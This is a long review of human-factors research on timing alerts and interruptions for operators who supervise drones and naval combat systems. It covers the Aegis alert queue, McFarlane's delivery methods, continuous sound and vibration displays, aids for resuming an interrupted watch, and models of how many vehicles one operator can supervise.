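An interruption may help only when the operator's attention has drifted and the interruption directs it back to something that needs attention. That would explain these results. The MIT students' attention had mostly not drifted. The soldiers' accuracy had fallen, but their prompts directed them to a rating scale rather than the map. Questions repeatedly directed the delivery pilots back to the traffic, but they overlooked the weather, which two of the three situation questions addressed only indirectly and the third not at all.

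Motivation could also explain much of this pattern. The delivery pilots were professionals under observation, and the MIT students had better pay and a better chance of winning a prize than Hart's participants. If so, people who want to do well stay attentive with or without a chime, and a chime does little to help people who lack that motivation.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by recruiting people who lose attention easily, as Mkrtchyan and colleagues proposed, and varying their pay and the use of a chime. Sessions would have no chime, a chime on a fixed schedule, or a chime only after the person had looked away for a set time. If drifting attention is the main cause, the chime triggered by looking away should help even poorly paid people, and the fixed schedule should help less. If motivation is the main cause, higher pay should improve attention regardless of the chime.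 Detecting a moderate difference between two versions of the session would take about 34 people who tried both, nearly four times as many as the MIT team tested.

The events would also have to be brief enough to miss. Hart's runner-up could argue about politics for two hours because his targets stayed available until he got to them. If a missile were on its way, looking back every 86 seconds would be too slow, and only an alert triggered by the missile would reach the operator in time.

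## The Aegis alert queue and four ways to time an interruption

A missile warning has to interrupt the operator at once, but the designer has some choice about when to deliver most alerts. Useful evidence on that choice comes from Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Between 30 and 35 sailors run it from one room, each with a separate job. Their work differs from supervising an aircraft, but an exercise produced figures for the alerts that reached one of them, and the accounts of Predator and Reaper crews contain no such figures. The Navy's unmanned aircraft programme was also interested in research on how to deliver such alerts.

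### An alert every 11.5 seconds

The Aegis identification supervisor decides whether each contact on the ship's radar is friendly, hostile or neutral, and keeps hundreds of these judgements up to date. According to McFarlane and Latorella, supervisors in a 1996 exercise on preventing friendly fire received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average. About 90 per cent of the alerts were informational and took 5 to 10 seconds to review and acknowledge. Alerts that required action took 30 to 60 seconds.

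If all the remaining alerts called for action, the average handling time was between

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 seconds

and

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 seconds.

Dividing by 11.5 gives a utilization of 65 to 130 per cent. At the fast end, the supervisor has 21 minutes in each hour left for watching the contacts. At the slow end, an hour's alerts need 78 minutes of work, so when about 52 alerts arrive in ten minutes, the supervisor finishes 40 and 12 are still waiting. The midpoints of the two ranges give 98 per cent, which leaves almost no time for anything else.

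Even at the fast end, alerts would often have to wait. If they arrived at random and the supervisor did nothing but handle them in order, standard queueing theory gives

average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where λ is the number of alerts per second (1/11.5), E[S²] is the average of the squared handling times (112.5) and ρ is the utilization (0.65). The result is about 14 seconds before the supervisor even starts on an alert. Most of that delay comes from the few alerts that take 30 seconds, because several others can arrive in the meantime.

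The informational alerts account for 60 per cent of the total handling time, although they require only acknowledgement. If the supervisor could take in that information without opening and dismissing each alert, utilization would fall to between 26 and 52 per cent, a larger reduction than faster handling of the action alerts would achieve.

A single combat aircraft would probably raise far fewer alerts. At one alert every ten minutes, the invented rate used earlier, the same handling times would take up 1 to 3 per cent of the operator's time. The Aegis figures are more relevant when an aircraft is under fire and several alerts arrive together.

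### What the queue concealed

The Aegis alert tool worked somewhat like an e-mail program that was always open. A buzzer sounded when a new alert arrived, and a window listed the three alerts with the highest priority. To read one, the supervisor pressed a button that always opened the alert at the top of the queue, which might not be the newest. The map of contacts showed nothing about an alert until the supervisor opened it.

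The supervisor therefore could not tell from the buzzer whether a new alert was urgent, or skip to it if it was. The supervisor also could not choose to handle several alerts together when they concerned the same group of aircraft. During a 60-second action alert, about five more alerts would arrive, more than the window could list.

When McFarlane and Latorella wrote, the Aegis ships had worked successfully for 25 years, but the volume of alerts had grown enormously, and the Navy had concluded that the interface could not handle future missions. The two researchers warned that operators under high stress might stop using the tool and lose access to information they needed. Even if every alert was true, a supervisor could learn that most needed no action and respond more slowly, much as with false alarms.

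### From the alert back to the watch

Latorella divided the handling of an interruption into four stages: detection, interpretation, integration and resumption. Suppose an operator is watching a parked vehicle through an aircraft's camera to see who gets in, and the aircraft's oil pressure starts to fall. The operator has to notice the warning, work out what it means, decide how to fit the response around the surveillance, and then resume watching the vehicle.

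She also described five ways in which people respond.

| Response | What the operator does about the oil warning |
|---|---|
| Oblivious dismissal | Does not notice it |
| Unintentional dismissal | Notices it but does not grasp its meaning |
| Intentional dismissal | Understands it and decides not to act |
| Preemptive integration | Drops the watch and deals with the engine until finished |
| Intentional integration | Weighs both tasks and plans when to do each |

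These distinctions help identify the right remedy. At Nogales, the technician heard the alarm but thought it signaled a lost satellite link, an unintentional dismissal that a louder alarm would not have prevented. The Illinois pilots who missed the gauge alarm during an inspection may have dismissed it obliviously or intentionally. A more noticeable sound might prevent an oblivious dismissal but not an intentional one.

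The model assumes that people can resume a task from the point where they left it. That assumption fits a checklist better than it fits surveillance, because the parked vehicle may have driven away while the operator was reading the engine display, and a reminder of the earlier task won't show who got in.

People can fail to resume even a checklist after an interruption. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes the crash of a Northwest Airlines aircraft leaving Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted the crew's checklist with new taxi instructions and a warning of possible wind shear. The crew handled the call but did not return to the checklist, and they took off with the flaps in the wrong position. They then mistook the resulting trouble for wind shear, possibly because the controller had just warned them about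 it.

Latorella's airline simulation provides more systematic evidence. Interrupted procedures contained errors 53 per cent more often than uninterrupted ones. This is a relative increase, so its importance depends on how often uninterrupted procedures went wrong. A rise from 2 procedures with errors in every 100 to 3 would roughly fit the figure, as would a rise from 40 to 61. Some of the errors mattered operationally. For example, interrupted pilots failed to tune to the tower's radio frequency about 14 per cent more often.

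The form of the instruction also mattered. Pilots did best overall when a visual instruction interrupted a visual task. They made the most errors in carrying out the instruction when a spoken one interrupted a visual task. In the Illinois experiments, a sound helped pilots whose eyes were busy, but the alarm only had to signal that a gauge had failed. An air traffic instruction contains details that pilots must remember if they cannot look at them again. An oil warning could use a sound to attract attention and text to give the pressure and the recommended action.

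Pilots were also slower to start on an instruction that arrived between two steps of a task than on one that arrived between tasks. A warning might therefore be less disruptive if it came a little later, provided that the engine problem was not urgent.

### Four ways to deliver one warning

McFarlane's taxonomy contains four methods of deciding when an interruption should occur. Each would treat the oil warning differently.

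With immediate delivery, the engine display opens as soon as the pressure falls, and the operator must respond to it. The operator learns about the engine problem quickly but may miss the person getting into the vehicle. This is the obvious choice if the engine is about to stop.

With negotiated delivery, a tone or an icon announces the warning, and the operator decides when to open it. The operator can keep watching until the person is inside, or ask a colleague to take over the camera. But the operator can also put the warning off for too long, especially if the tone or icon does not indicate how serious the warning is.

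With mediated delivery, software estimates how busy the operator is and holds the warning until a better moment. This estimate may be hard to make. An operator staring at a parked vehicle presses no buttons, so software that counts commands might classify them as idle just before what could be the most important few seconds of the watch. McFarlane and Latorella judged that the Pilot's Associate programme had not inferred fighter pilots' intentions well enough, even though its software dealt with a limited set of tasks.

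With scheduled delivery, reports arrive at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes. The operator can plan around them, but at that interval a fault that occurs at a random moment goes unreported for seven and a half minutes on average. That delay might be acceptable for a routine fuel total, but hardly for falling oil pressure.

Scheduling works better when the source of the interruption can wait. McFarlane and Latorella describe a university physicist who took time-management training and then posted hours for student visits. His time on important work rose from 28 minutes a day to 2 hours 19 minutes. His students could save their questions for those hours, but an operator can't schedule when an engine fault occurs.

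### Testing the methods with a video game

McFarlane compared the four methods in an experiment with 18 men and 18 women, whose median age was 21. He recruited 28 through e-mails to engineering students and six from a Navy research laboratory. Participants played a game in which diplomats jumped from an overrun embassy. The player moved stretcher-bearers to bounce each diplomat at three places in turn, until he landed safely in a truck. Fifty-nine diplomats jumped in each 4.5-minute trial.

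A second task interrupted the game eighty times per trial. The player had to choose which of two coloured shapes matched a third, by colour or by shape depending on the on-screen instruction. The matching task covered the game, which continued to run behind it.

Under immediate delivery, each match appeared as soon as it was due. Under negotiated delivery, the screen flashed for 0.15 seconds and the player could open or hide the waiting matches at any time. The mediated version counted the diplomats in the air and held matches back when there were many, but kept the queue to about six at most. The scheduled version presented all waiting matches every 25 seconds. Every player used all four versions and also did each task alone. They practiced for about an hour before the hour whose results were used.

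One participant's published scores illustrate how interruptions hurt performance. Out of 118 diplomats in two trials, this person saved 80 with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated delivery, 46 with immediate or mediated delivery and 39 with scheduled delivery. Statistical comparisons for the whole group show the same order. Players saved reliably more diplomats with negotiated delivery than with any other method and reliably fewer with scheduled delivery, while immediate and mediated delivery did not differ reliably.

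The matching task produced a different order.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Matches completed | Immediate and mediated | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Promptness of matches | Immediate | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Fewest wrong matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated and mediated | Immediate and scheduled |

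McFarlane concluded that negotiated delivery was best overall, but that immediate delivery was better where small delays matter. The evidence that immediate delivery made people careless is less clear. Players got more matches wrong with it than with any other method, but some of the extra errors may have come from attempting more matches. As a share of matches attempted, the difference in errors was reliable only against scheduled delivery.

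He had already reported the experiment in his dissertation, *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (1998), and in a conference paper, *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (1999), so the three publications count as one piece of evidence. According to the conference paper, players using negotiated delivery took longer because they put the matches off, with no sign that they spent the time choosing more carefully.

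The mediated version treated failing players as if they had time to spare. While a player was doing matches, unseen diplomats fell to the ground. When the game reappeared, few were left in the air, so the software classed the workload as low and presented more matches. This flaw could matter more in a combat aircraft, where similar software might treat an operator who had stopped responding to messages as available for more of them. McFarlane suggested measuring the rate at which diplomats jumped, which did not depend on how well the player was doing.

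Seventeen players preferred negotiated delivery, seven mediated, six immediate and five scheduled, and one gave an invalid answer. Players tended to save more diplomats with the method they preferred, but they stated their preference after playing, so success may have shaped it. Their ratings of their multitasking skill did not predict how well they did. In a pilot test, one person did not notice that the number of interruptions per trial had ranged from 38 to 87, so operators may be poor judges of their own alert load.

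### From the game to the aircraft

The game resembled supervising an aircraft in some important ways. Events continued while the player looked elsewhere, several needed attention at once, and the player could act on only one at a time. McFarlane designed the two tasks to resemble the work of the Aegis identification supervisor. But he wrote in the 1999 paper that the results alone could not support formal design guidelines, and he called the guidelines in the 2002 article tentative.

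The biggest difference is the rate of interruption. A match became due every 3.4 seconds, so players using negotiated delivery could save up several and do them together, but an operator with one oil warning has nothing to group it with. McFarlane asked for tests with fewer interruptions and cited an office study in which people answered the telephone at once when calls were rare, but chose their own moment when calls were frequent. On a quiet patrol, immediate delivery may therefore do much less harm than it did in the game.

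The matches also hid the whole game, whereas a console could show engine data beside the camera picture. Hiding the game probably made immediate delivery look worse than it need be on an aircraft. On the other hand, the trials lasted less than five minutes and kept the players busy throughout. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an operator whose attention has drifted after two hours, and who might well miss a flash lasting 0.15 seconds.

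McFarlane told players that the two tasks were equally important, and a late match did no further harm. On an aircraft, a delay can be harmless for several minutes and then become disastrous. The longest safe delay is

time until serious harm − time needed to understand the alert and act

In an invented example, an aircraft's engine will fail in ten minutes, and the operator needs six to diagnose the fault and reach a safe landing area. The operator can therefore spend up to four minutes finishing the watch. If a missile will arrive in 20 seconds and the response takes 20, the operator has no time to negotiate the interruption.

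A designer could begin with a negotiated alert and make it immediate as the safe delay runs out. The collision alerts in NASA's simulation worked similarly, with a caution followed by a more urgent warning. Three of McFarlane's players proposed a different combination, in which software would normally choose when to interrupt but the player could overrule it.

Even negotiating an interruption may not be worth the effort when the information is brief. McFarlane and Latorella describe a telephone experiment by Katz on people who received a second call during a conversation. One system played the new caller's details automatically, blocking the conversation for about a second. The other sounded a beep and waited for the user to press a button. Participants preferred the automatic version by three to one because they did not have to break off the conversation to use it. The Aegis supervisor had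 to press a button even for alerts that only gave information, so displaying those alerts without requiring a response might have been better than giving the supervisor more control over them.

### Chat, missiles and a 15-second veto

Negotiated delivery also depends on the operator choosing the right interruption. In simulations where one person supervised several of the Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight and could redirect them, some operators fixated on chat messages, a secondary task, and their control of the missiles suffered. A message from another person may be harder to put off than a change on a map because someone is waiting for the answer.

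Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan also report, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, that operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace was slow or fast. Operators with 16 also had poorer situation awareness, meaning that they knew less about what was happening, what it meant and what was likely to happen next. Although the operators did not steer the missiles by hand, there was still a limit on how many one person could supervise. An operator with a single aircraft has far fewer vehicles to supervise, but could still become absorbed in chat.

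Delay becomes more dangerous when the automation acts without approval. The Army's Patriot air-defence system can run under management by consent, where it launches only if an operator approves, or management by exception, where it launches unless an operator objects. Cummings and colleagues write that crews usually left it in management by exception, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject a launch. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues attribute these friendly-fire incidents at least partly to a poor understanding of human limits in supervisory control. The radar could also show false targets when other Patriot batteries were nearby.

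An Aegis supervisor needed 30 to 60 seconds to handle one action alert. An operator who spent that long on another task could miss a 15-second veto period entirely, and the launch would go ahead. Negotiated delivery is therefore a poor match for management by exception unless the automation also waits. Under management by consent, a late answer may mean a missed opportunity, but the automation does not release a weapon without approval.

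### What became of the Navy's project

McFarlane's research became part of a Navy project called Human Alerting and Interruption Logistics, or HAIL. The project's version for surface ships was due to start in 2002. McFarlane, by then at Lockheed Martin, led the team, which aimed to build better alerting into future Aegis systems.

HAIL also appears in the Navy's 2001 plans for unmanned aircraft, alongside the requirement to alert the operator within five seconds. It would help operators negotiate when to leave a task and how to return to it. Mersten described HAIL as "one approach" to helping people handle several tasks, so the programme was considering it but had not committed to it. The Navy's airborne battle-management programme and Lockheed Martin had paid for part of the work. The plan was to add the technology to various naval systems in stages.

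Mersten's paper and the 2002 review by McFarlane and Latorella describe HAIL at the planning stage. Neither shows that it entered service on a ship or an unmanned aircraft, or that it reduced the Aegis supervisor's workload.

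## Continuous signals and aids for resuming an interrupted watch

HAIL's designers wanted to help people leave a task and return to it later. Researchers at MIT, where the chime experiment took place, built and tested an aid for each part. One replaces an alert's single beep with a continuous sound or vibration, so the operator can follow a reading without looking at it. This helps with detection, the first of Latorella's four stages of interruption. The other helps with resumption, the last stage, by showing returning operators what changed while they were away.

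### A sound that follows the aircraft

Hospitals already use continuous sound to monitor patients. A pulse oximeter beeps with each heartbeat, and the anaesthetist can hear from the pitch how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Graham and Cummings (2007), in *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, tested a similar idea for unmanned aircraft with 44 military participants and analysed the results of 39. Most were young officers, and none of the 39 was a drone operator.

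Each participant spent 30 minutes supervising one simulated armed aircraft and another 30 supervising four. The aircraft flew planned routes, and the participant armed and fired their weapons during set periods. In each session, whether with one aircraft or four, wind blew an aircraft off course four times and made an aircraft late for a target four times. Participants also had to click a button whenever they heard the word "push" in recorded radio traffic, which happened 62 times per session.

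The single beeps imitated those of the Army's Shadow control station. One sounded when an aircraft had completely left its course line, and another, lower in pitch, when it was going to be late. *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a journal article by Donmez, Cummings and Graham on the same experiment, compares the continuous course sound to wind in a convertible car. This sound grew stronger as the aircraft drifted. The continuous lateness sound resembled an organ chord. It changed when an aircraft was going to be late, with a different chord for each of three target priorities. The new chord lasted until the participant dealt with the problem or the aircraft moved on.

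Each participant heard one of four combinations. The table compares average response times with those of the group that had beeps for both events. The lateness figures are ratios because the researchers analysed the logarithms of those times.

| Course sound | Lateness sound | Course response: one aircraft | Course: four | Lateness response: one aircraft | Lateness: four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
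| Beep | Continuous | 0.72 s faster | 0.39 s slower | 1.1 times as long | 1.1 times as long |
| Continuous | Beep | 2.28 s faster | 2.05 s faster | 1.6 times as long | 3.0 times as long |
| Continuous | Continuous | 2.73 s faster | 0.86 s faster | 0.9 times as long | 1.3 times as long |

Each group had only nine or ten people, so most of these differences are uncertain. When Donmez and colleagues pooled the groups, the continuous course sound shortened responses to course deviations by 1.9 seconds, or 19 per cent. Part of that gain was probably because the continuous sound began to change before the aircraft had left its course, whereas the beep came only afterwards. One participant who heard beeps reported seeing the drift but waiting for the beep to confirm it.

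The continuous lateness sound, a chord, did not bring the same gain. An aircraft was either late or on time, so the chord could not give early warning the way the wind sound did.

### When one sound hides another

People who had to hear a beep over the continuous course sound responded most slowly to lateness. With four aircraft, they took about three times as long as people who had beeps for both events. Graham and Cummings report a p-value of 0.07 for this difference, but their confidence interval is about 1.4 to 6 times as long, which would make it significant.

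They attributed the delay to masking, in which one sound makes another hard to hear. The lateness beep lasted less than a fiftieth of a second and did not repeat. Multiple-resource theory explains why a sound can help someone whose eyes are busy, but two sounds compete for the same sense. The chord avoided this problem because it kept playing. Sixteen participants asked for more than a simple beep, and many wanted an alert that lasted until they dealt with it. A repeating beep might therefore have worked as well as the chord, but the experiment did not test one.

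Participants responded to every late arrival, probably because the display also marked it in red. They missed 9 of 312 course deviations. Six of those misses came from the group that heard a beep for course deviations and a continuous chord for lateness, so the chord may sometimes have hidden the beep.

Graham and Cummings concluded that two continuous sounds gave the best performance. The averages support this for one aircraft, but with four, people who heard two beeps responded to lateness somewhat faster than people who heard two continuous sounds, though the difference was not reliable. The course sound also followed only the aircraft furthest off course, which does not limit an operator with one aircraft. The masking was also weaker with one aircraft and could have been due to chance. But a combat aircraft has many readings besides its course, and giving each its own continuous sound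 would bring the masking back.

The type of sound did not reliably affect workload, measured by participants' ratings and by the number of radio calls they missed. Some participants still found the constant sound tiring or overwhelming. After hearing it for only about an hour, many, including Air Force pilots, did not want to listen to it "for hours at a time day after day". The researchers suggested limiting it to short, risky parts of a mission. That would suit an attack better than a quiet patrol, but operators are more likely to stop looking at the display during a patrol.

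If a continuous sound stopped, the operator would have a chance of noticing that the alert system had failed, the problem Bainbridge raised. Turning the sound off in normal conditions, as some participants proposed, would lose this possible advantage, because a system that beeps only when something is wrong is also silent when it has broken down. The experiment did not test this.

### Vibration and pressure

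Touch might avoid the masking problem in control stations, which are often noisy. Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008), in *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, ran a pilot study with 13 people, most of them members of the laboratory, and analysed data from 12. Participants supervised the same four simulated aircraft, but a vibrating wristband indicated course deviations and an inflating vest indicated late arrivals.

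Each participant tried two versions of the wristband and vest signals. In the continuous version, the wristband buzzed throughout the session, using more motors and shorter gaps the further the aircraft drifted off course. At three degrees off course, one motor buzzed about every six seconds, and at nine degrees, three motors buzzed every two and a half seconds. The vest stayed inflated until the participant dealt with the late arrival. In the threshold version, all five motors buzzed once, for 0.6 seconds, when the aircraft was ten degrees off course, and the vest inflated for only two seconds.

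Participants responded to course deviations 2.46 seconds faster with the continuous version, much as they had with sound. They responded to late arrivals 1.74 seconds faster with the threshold version. The researchers concluded that continuous feedback suits gradual changes and threshold feedback suits sudden ones.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The threshold version always filled all eight of the vest's air bladders, while the continuous version filled four for a low-priority target and six for a medium one, so the threshold signal was often stronger. The researchers also removed five slow responses, of 34 to 42 seconds, four of them from the threshold version. Including them would have added about three seconds to the threshold version's average and less than one to the continuous version's, enough to cancel its advantage. At least two of the five seem to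 have come from faults in the vest, so it is reasonable to leave them out of a comparison of signals, but they still matter when choosing equipment.

Most participants preferred the threshold wristband. Some thought the constant buzzing slowed them down, although on average they were faster with it. Several suggested a wristband that stayed still until the aircraft had drifted a certain distance and then buzzed harder as it drifted further. As with sound, workload did not differ reliably between the versions. Every session used vibration or pressure, so the results don't measure how much either version helped. Some participants stopped looking for problems and waited for the signal, the same reliance that made missed alerts harmful in the Illinois simulator.

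An aircraft that flies its own route should seldom leave its course, so these results matter more for other readings that drift, such as fuel or engine temperature. A continuous signal could also convey part of an alert's meaning, such as how far a reading has moved, which would help operators interpret the alert as well as detect it. But participants struggled to tell the vest's pressure levels apart, and a continuous signal takes some attention even when nothing is wrong. Donmez and colleagues' journal article cites an earlier study in which people typed poems while a continuous sound tracked file downloads. The sound seemed to help them follow the downloads but disrupted their typing more than a single alert did.

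### What the operator loses while away

An operator who turns from a map to an engine display must then work out what has changed on the map and remember what he or she was about to do there.

Something that appears or moves in plain view usually catches the operator's eye. A change that happens while the operator is looking elsewhere is easy to miss, because the only clue is a difference between the new picture and the remembered one. Psychologists call the failure to notice such differences change blindness. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) reviews research in which people missed even large changes after looking away, and in which deliberately concentrating was not enough to prevent this.

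In the psychologists Altmann and Trafton's theory of memory for suspended goals, a goal becomes less active in memory once a person turns to something else, and other goals can take its place. The person can slow this by fixing the goal in mind before leaving, and a visible cue on returning can bring it back. Two intervals therefore matter. The interruption lag, from the alert to the start of the interrupting task, gives the person a chance to prepare. The resumption lag runs from the end of that task to the first step of the old one.

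Wan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Altmann and Trafton gave people two cues. A picture of an eyeball warned that an interruption was coming, and the mouse cursor later marked where they had stopped. People with the cues resumed substantially sooner than people without them. An operator could take a few seconds to note which vehicle to check again before answering a low-oil warning, but not before answering a missile warning.

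A cursor left in place would help less on a map that has kept changing, so tools for aircraft supervisors focus on showing what has changed.

### Replaying the map

Wan and colleagues report that St. John and colleagues tested a recording as an aid for resuming an interrupted watch in a simulation of air warfare and found that it did not help people identify changes. It also delayed their return to work, because they watched it even when they gained nothing from it. Markers on the map made changes easier to find but cluttered the picture. A table of important changes beside the map worked best, and clicking on a row highlighted the corresponding object.

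*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) describes an aid meant to combine the table's brevity with the recording's images. The aid added a third screen with a timeline of small icons called bookmarks. Each of the four aircraft had its own row, and two more rows showed targets and threats appearing or disappearing. Clicking on a bookmark displayed the map as it had been at that moment, with the relevant object in green. A second version could also play back any chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

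Nine students tested the idea in 35-minute missions, some with bookmarks only, some with bookmarks and playback, and some with neither. Six times, the student went to another room for about two minutes to find streets and buildings on an online map. On returning, the student faced either a simple decision, with one workable response, or a complex one, where the best response depended on what had happened during the absence. In one complex case, a threat had appeared on an aircraft's route and was moving south, so the student needed to send the aircraft around the north side of the threat.

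The tool had no reliable effect on how quickly the students recovered. They tended to be faster with it after complex changes, particularly with bookmarks alone. They tended to be slower with it after simple changes, because they checked the timeline before taking an action that the map already made obvious. Students with either version of the tool reported 90 per cent of the events that happened while they were away, compared with 75 per cent for those without it.

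Decisions after simple changes were not significantly more accurate with the tool, though Scott and colleagues describe them that way. The p-value was 0.102, above even their lenient threshold of 0.1. There was no sign of a gain after complex changes. The tool showed what had happened but gave little help in relating it to the current map. Several students found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the target and threat bookmarks to make decisions, and used those on the aircraft's status only to fill in the researchers' report of events.

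### A timeline for mission commanders

Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, tested a simpler timeline on people in a different role, that of a mission commander overseeing three simulated drone operators while a convoy crossed dangerous ground. The commander could stop the convoy, request more surveillance or move an aircraft from one operator to another. Three large wall screens showed the mission. The timeline was on a nearby tablet, with rows for attacks on the convoy, lost aircraft, communication failures and "late strikes", meaning attacks on targets that would come too late to protect the convoy. Clicking a bookmark in any row except communication failures displayed more information on the wall map for five seconds.

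Twelve people aged 18 to 23 took part, six of them students training to be officers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without the timeline. Each left the room three times to do puzzles or other paper exercises for one minute, but technical problems made the data from the third interruption unusable. The researchers measured how long each participant took after returning to take the first action to deal with the situation.

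With the timeline, participants without military training took on average 1.25 seconds longer, and those with military training took 25 seconds longer. The non-military group tended to make better decisions on complex problems when they had the timeline, about as good as those of the officer trainees. The timeline had no reliable overall effect on recovery time or accuracy, and the convoy fared about equally well with and without it.

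The 25-second figure needs caution because the standard deviation reported for the whole military group, 6.6 seconds, is too small for two parts of that group to have differed by 25 seconds. The larger number may refer only to complex decisions. According to the computer's records, only two people, one from each background, clicked on the timeline. The officer trainees may have studied it without clicking, as the researchers suspected, or the few who had it may have been slower anyway. Participants said that looking back and forth between the tablet and the wall was distracting.

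Most participants relied on memory instead. Five of the twelve compared the map with how they remembered it from before the interruption. Another six also did this and noted the time when they left, so they could look for messages that had arrived since. These methods probably worked because the participants were away for only a minute, and a longer absence would put more strain on memory.

Later work was more encouraging. In *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, Sasangohar (2009) moved the timeline onto the wall map and highlighted late strikes automatically, so the commander no longer had to look at the tablet or click to find them. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) tested an interactive timeline on a separate display. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery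 Aids for Mission Control Operations*, people recovered faster and more accurately with the timeline. This conflicts with the slower recovery in 2008 and suggests that a separate screen does not always cancel the benefit.

### The time it takes to look back

If recovery time is measured as the seconds before the first action, time spent checking counts as wasted. A commander who acts after eight seconds without noticing a new threat scores better than one who finds it after thirty. Participants in both experiments also left the room. An operator who answers an alert at the same console might still glimpse the map and have less to catch up on.

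Looking back also takes attention from the present. While the operator studies a recording, new events can pass unnoticed, and the operator then needs to replay those too. If the interruption lasted T seconds and the recording plays at k times normal speed, catching up completely takes

T/k + T/k² + T/k³ + … = T / (k − 1) seconds

After a two-minute interruption, an operator who replays the missed period catches up in about 13 seconds at ten times normal speed, in two minutes at twice normal speed, and never at normal speed.

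Bookmarks avoid most of this delay, but only for events the software detects. It can easily record that a threat appeared or an aircraft changed course. In the earlier example of the parked vehicle, it might not detect that someone had got in, so the operator would have to replay the video. If getting in took, say, five seconds, it would last half a second at ten times normal speed, and the operator could easily miss it again.

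## Systems that direct the operator's attention

A replay helps operators catch up on past events, whereas other systems try to direct their attention to an event while there is still time to act. The usefulness of such a system depends on how much performance suffers when the operator's attention is elsewhere. Researchers have studied this mainly by asking how many aircraft one person can supervise.

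### The cost of waiting

The simplest model, which researchers first devised for ground robots, needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore it. While one vehicle runs by itself, the operator can attend to NT/IT others, so the most that one person can supervise is

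capacity = NT / IT + 1

If each aircraft can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of work, the operator can attend to six others in those 120 seconds, for a total of seven. Supervising all seven would keep the operator busy 100 per cent of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying below that level would limit this operator to four aircraft.

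The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each aircraft the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell dropped this assumption by adding wait time (WT), during which an aircraft needs the operator but does not have the operator's attention:

capacity = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each aircraft in the example waits 20 seconds before each interaction, it takes up 40 seconds instead of 20, and capacity falls from seven aircraft to four (120/40 + 1 = 4).

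An aircraft may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs help. Either overload or boredom can cause this loss of awareness, and the resulting wait can last from seconds to minutes. WT is the sum of these two kinds of wait. The aircraft also waits while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do, but the model includes that wait in IT.

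The wait within IT includes the time the operator needs to reorient after switching from another task. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, because mouse clicks do not show when a person has understood a new problem.

Adding wait time to the denominator makes sense when the wait comes from lost awareness, because the operator is then not helping any aircraft. It makes less sense when the wait comes from a queue, because the operator is then working on another aircraft and the formula already counts that work. Long queues therefore make the estimate lower than it needs to be. Cummings and Mitchell present the estimate as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many aircraft a person could control.

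### One aircraft with several alerts

The formula assumes identical, independent vehicles, so it cannot give how many subsystems one person can supervise on a single aircraft. An engine fault and a missile warning differ in how long they can wait, and one fault can cause another. But events on a single aircraft can also wait in a queue or go unnoticed.

In a hypothetical example, an operator needs 40 seconds to deal with an oil warning. A data-link warning sounds 10 seconds after the operator starts, so it waits 30 seconds. Fuel has also been leaking for three minutes, but no alert has sounded and the operator has not looked at the gauge.

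A fuel alert could have ended the unnoticed wait minutes earlier. But it would not shorten the 30-second wait for the data link, and if it sounded during the oil problem, it would add a third task to the queue. To shorten the queue, the operator would have to work faster or let software take over some of the work. Software that only ranked the tasks could still make the least urgent one wait longest.

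On a quiet patrol with one aircraft, two events will seldom need attention at once, so most delays in responding probably occur because the operator has not noticed an event.

### Four kinds of help with a strike

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment with four simulated armed aircraft. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* also describes the experiment, and *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) is the full report. The three publications count as one piece of evidence.

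Twelve people took part, most of them officer trainees or serving officers. Nine had piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. The aircraft flew their planned routes to attack air defences, and the participants replanned when threats, targets or faults appeared. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. The simulation ran at about four times real speed, so the events in each session would be spread over about two hours in a real strike.

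Each participant had one of four kinds of support.

| Support | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of the schedule and the next expected action |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline covering the next 15 minutes |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and suggestions for spreading out the work |
| Super-active | The timeline, with software that armed and fired weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds |

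Super-active support is management by exception. Participants with active or super-active support dealt with problems faster after turning to them, but most of the waiting occurred before that. Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Waiting due to lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, apparently per session, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds of interaction.

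Counting the waits lowered the calculated capacity in the busier session by 36 per cent with super-active support and by as much as 67 per cent with other kinds. Relieving participants of arming and firing therefore did not keep them aware of everything else. But each figure comes from three people, and the kind of support had no reliable overall effect on the waiting caused by lost awareness (p = 0.144).

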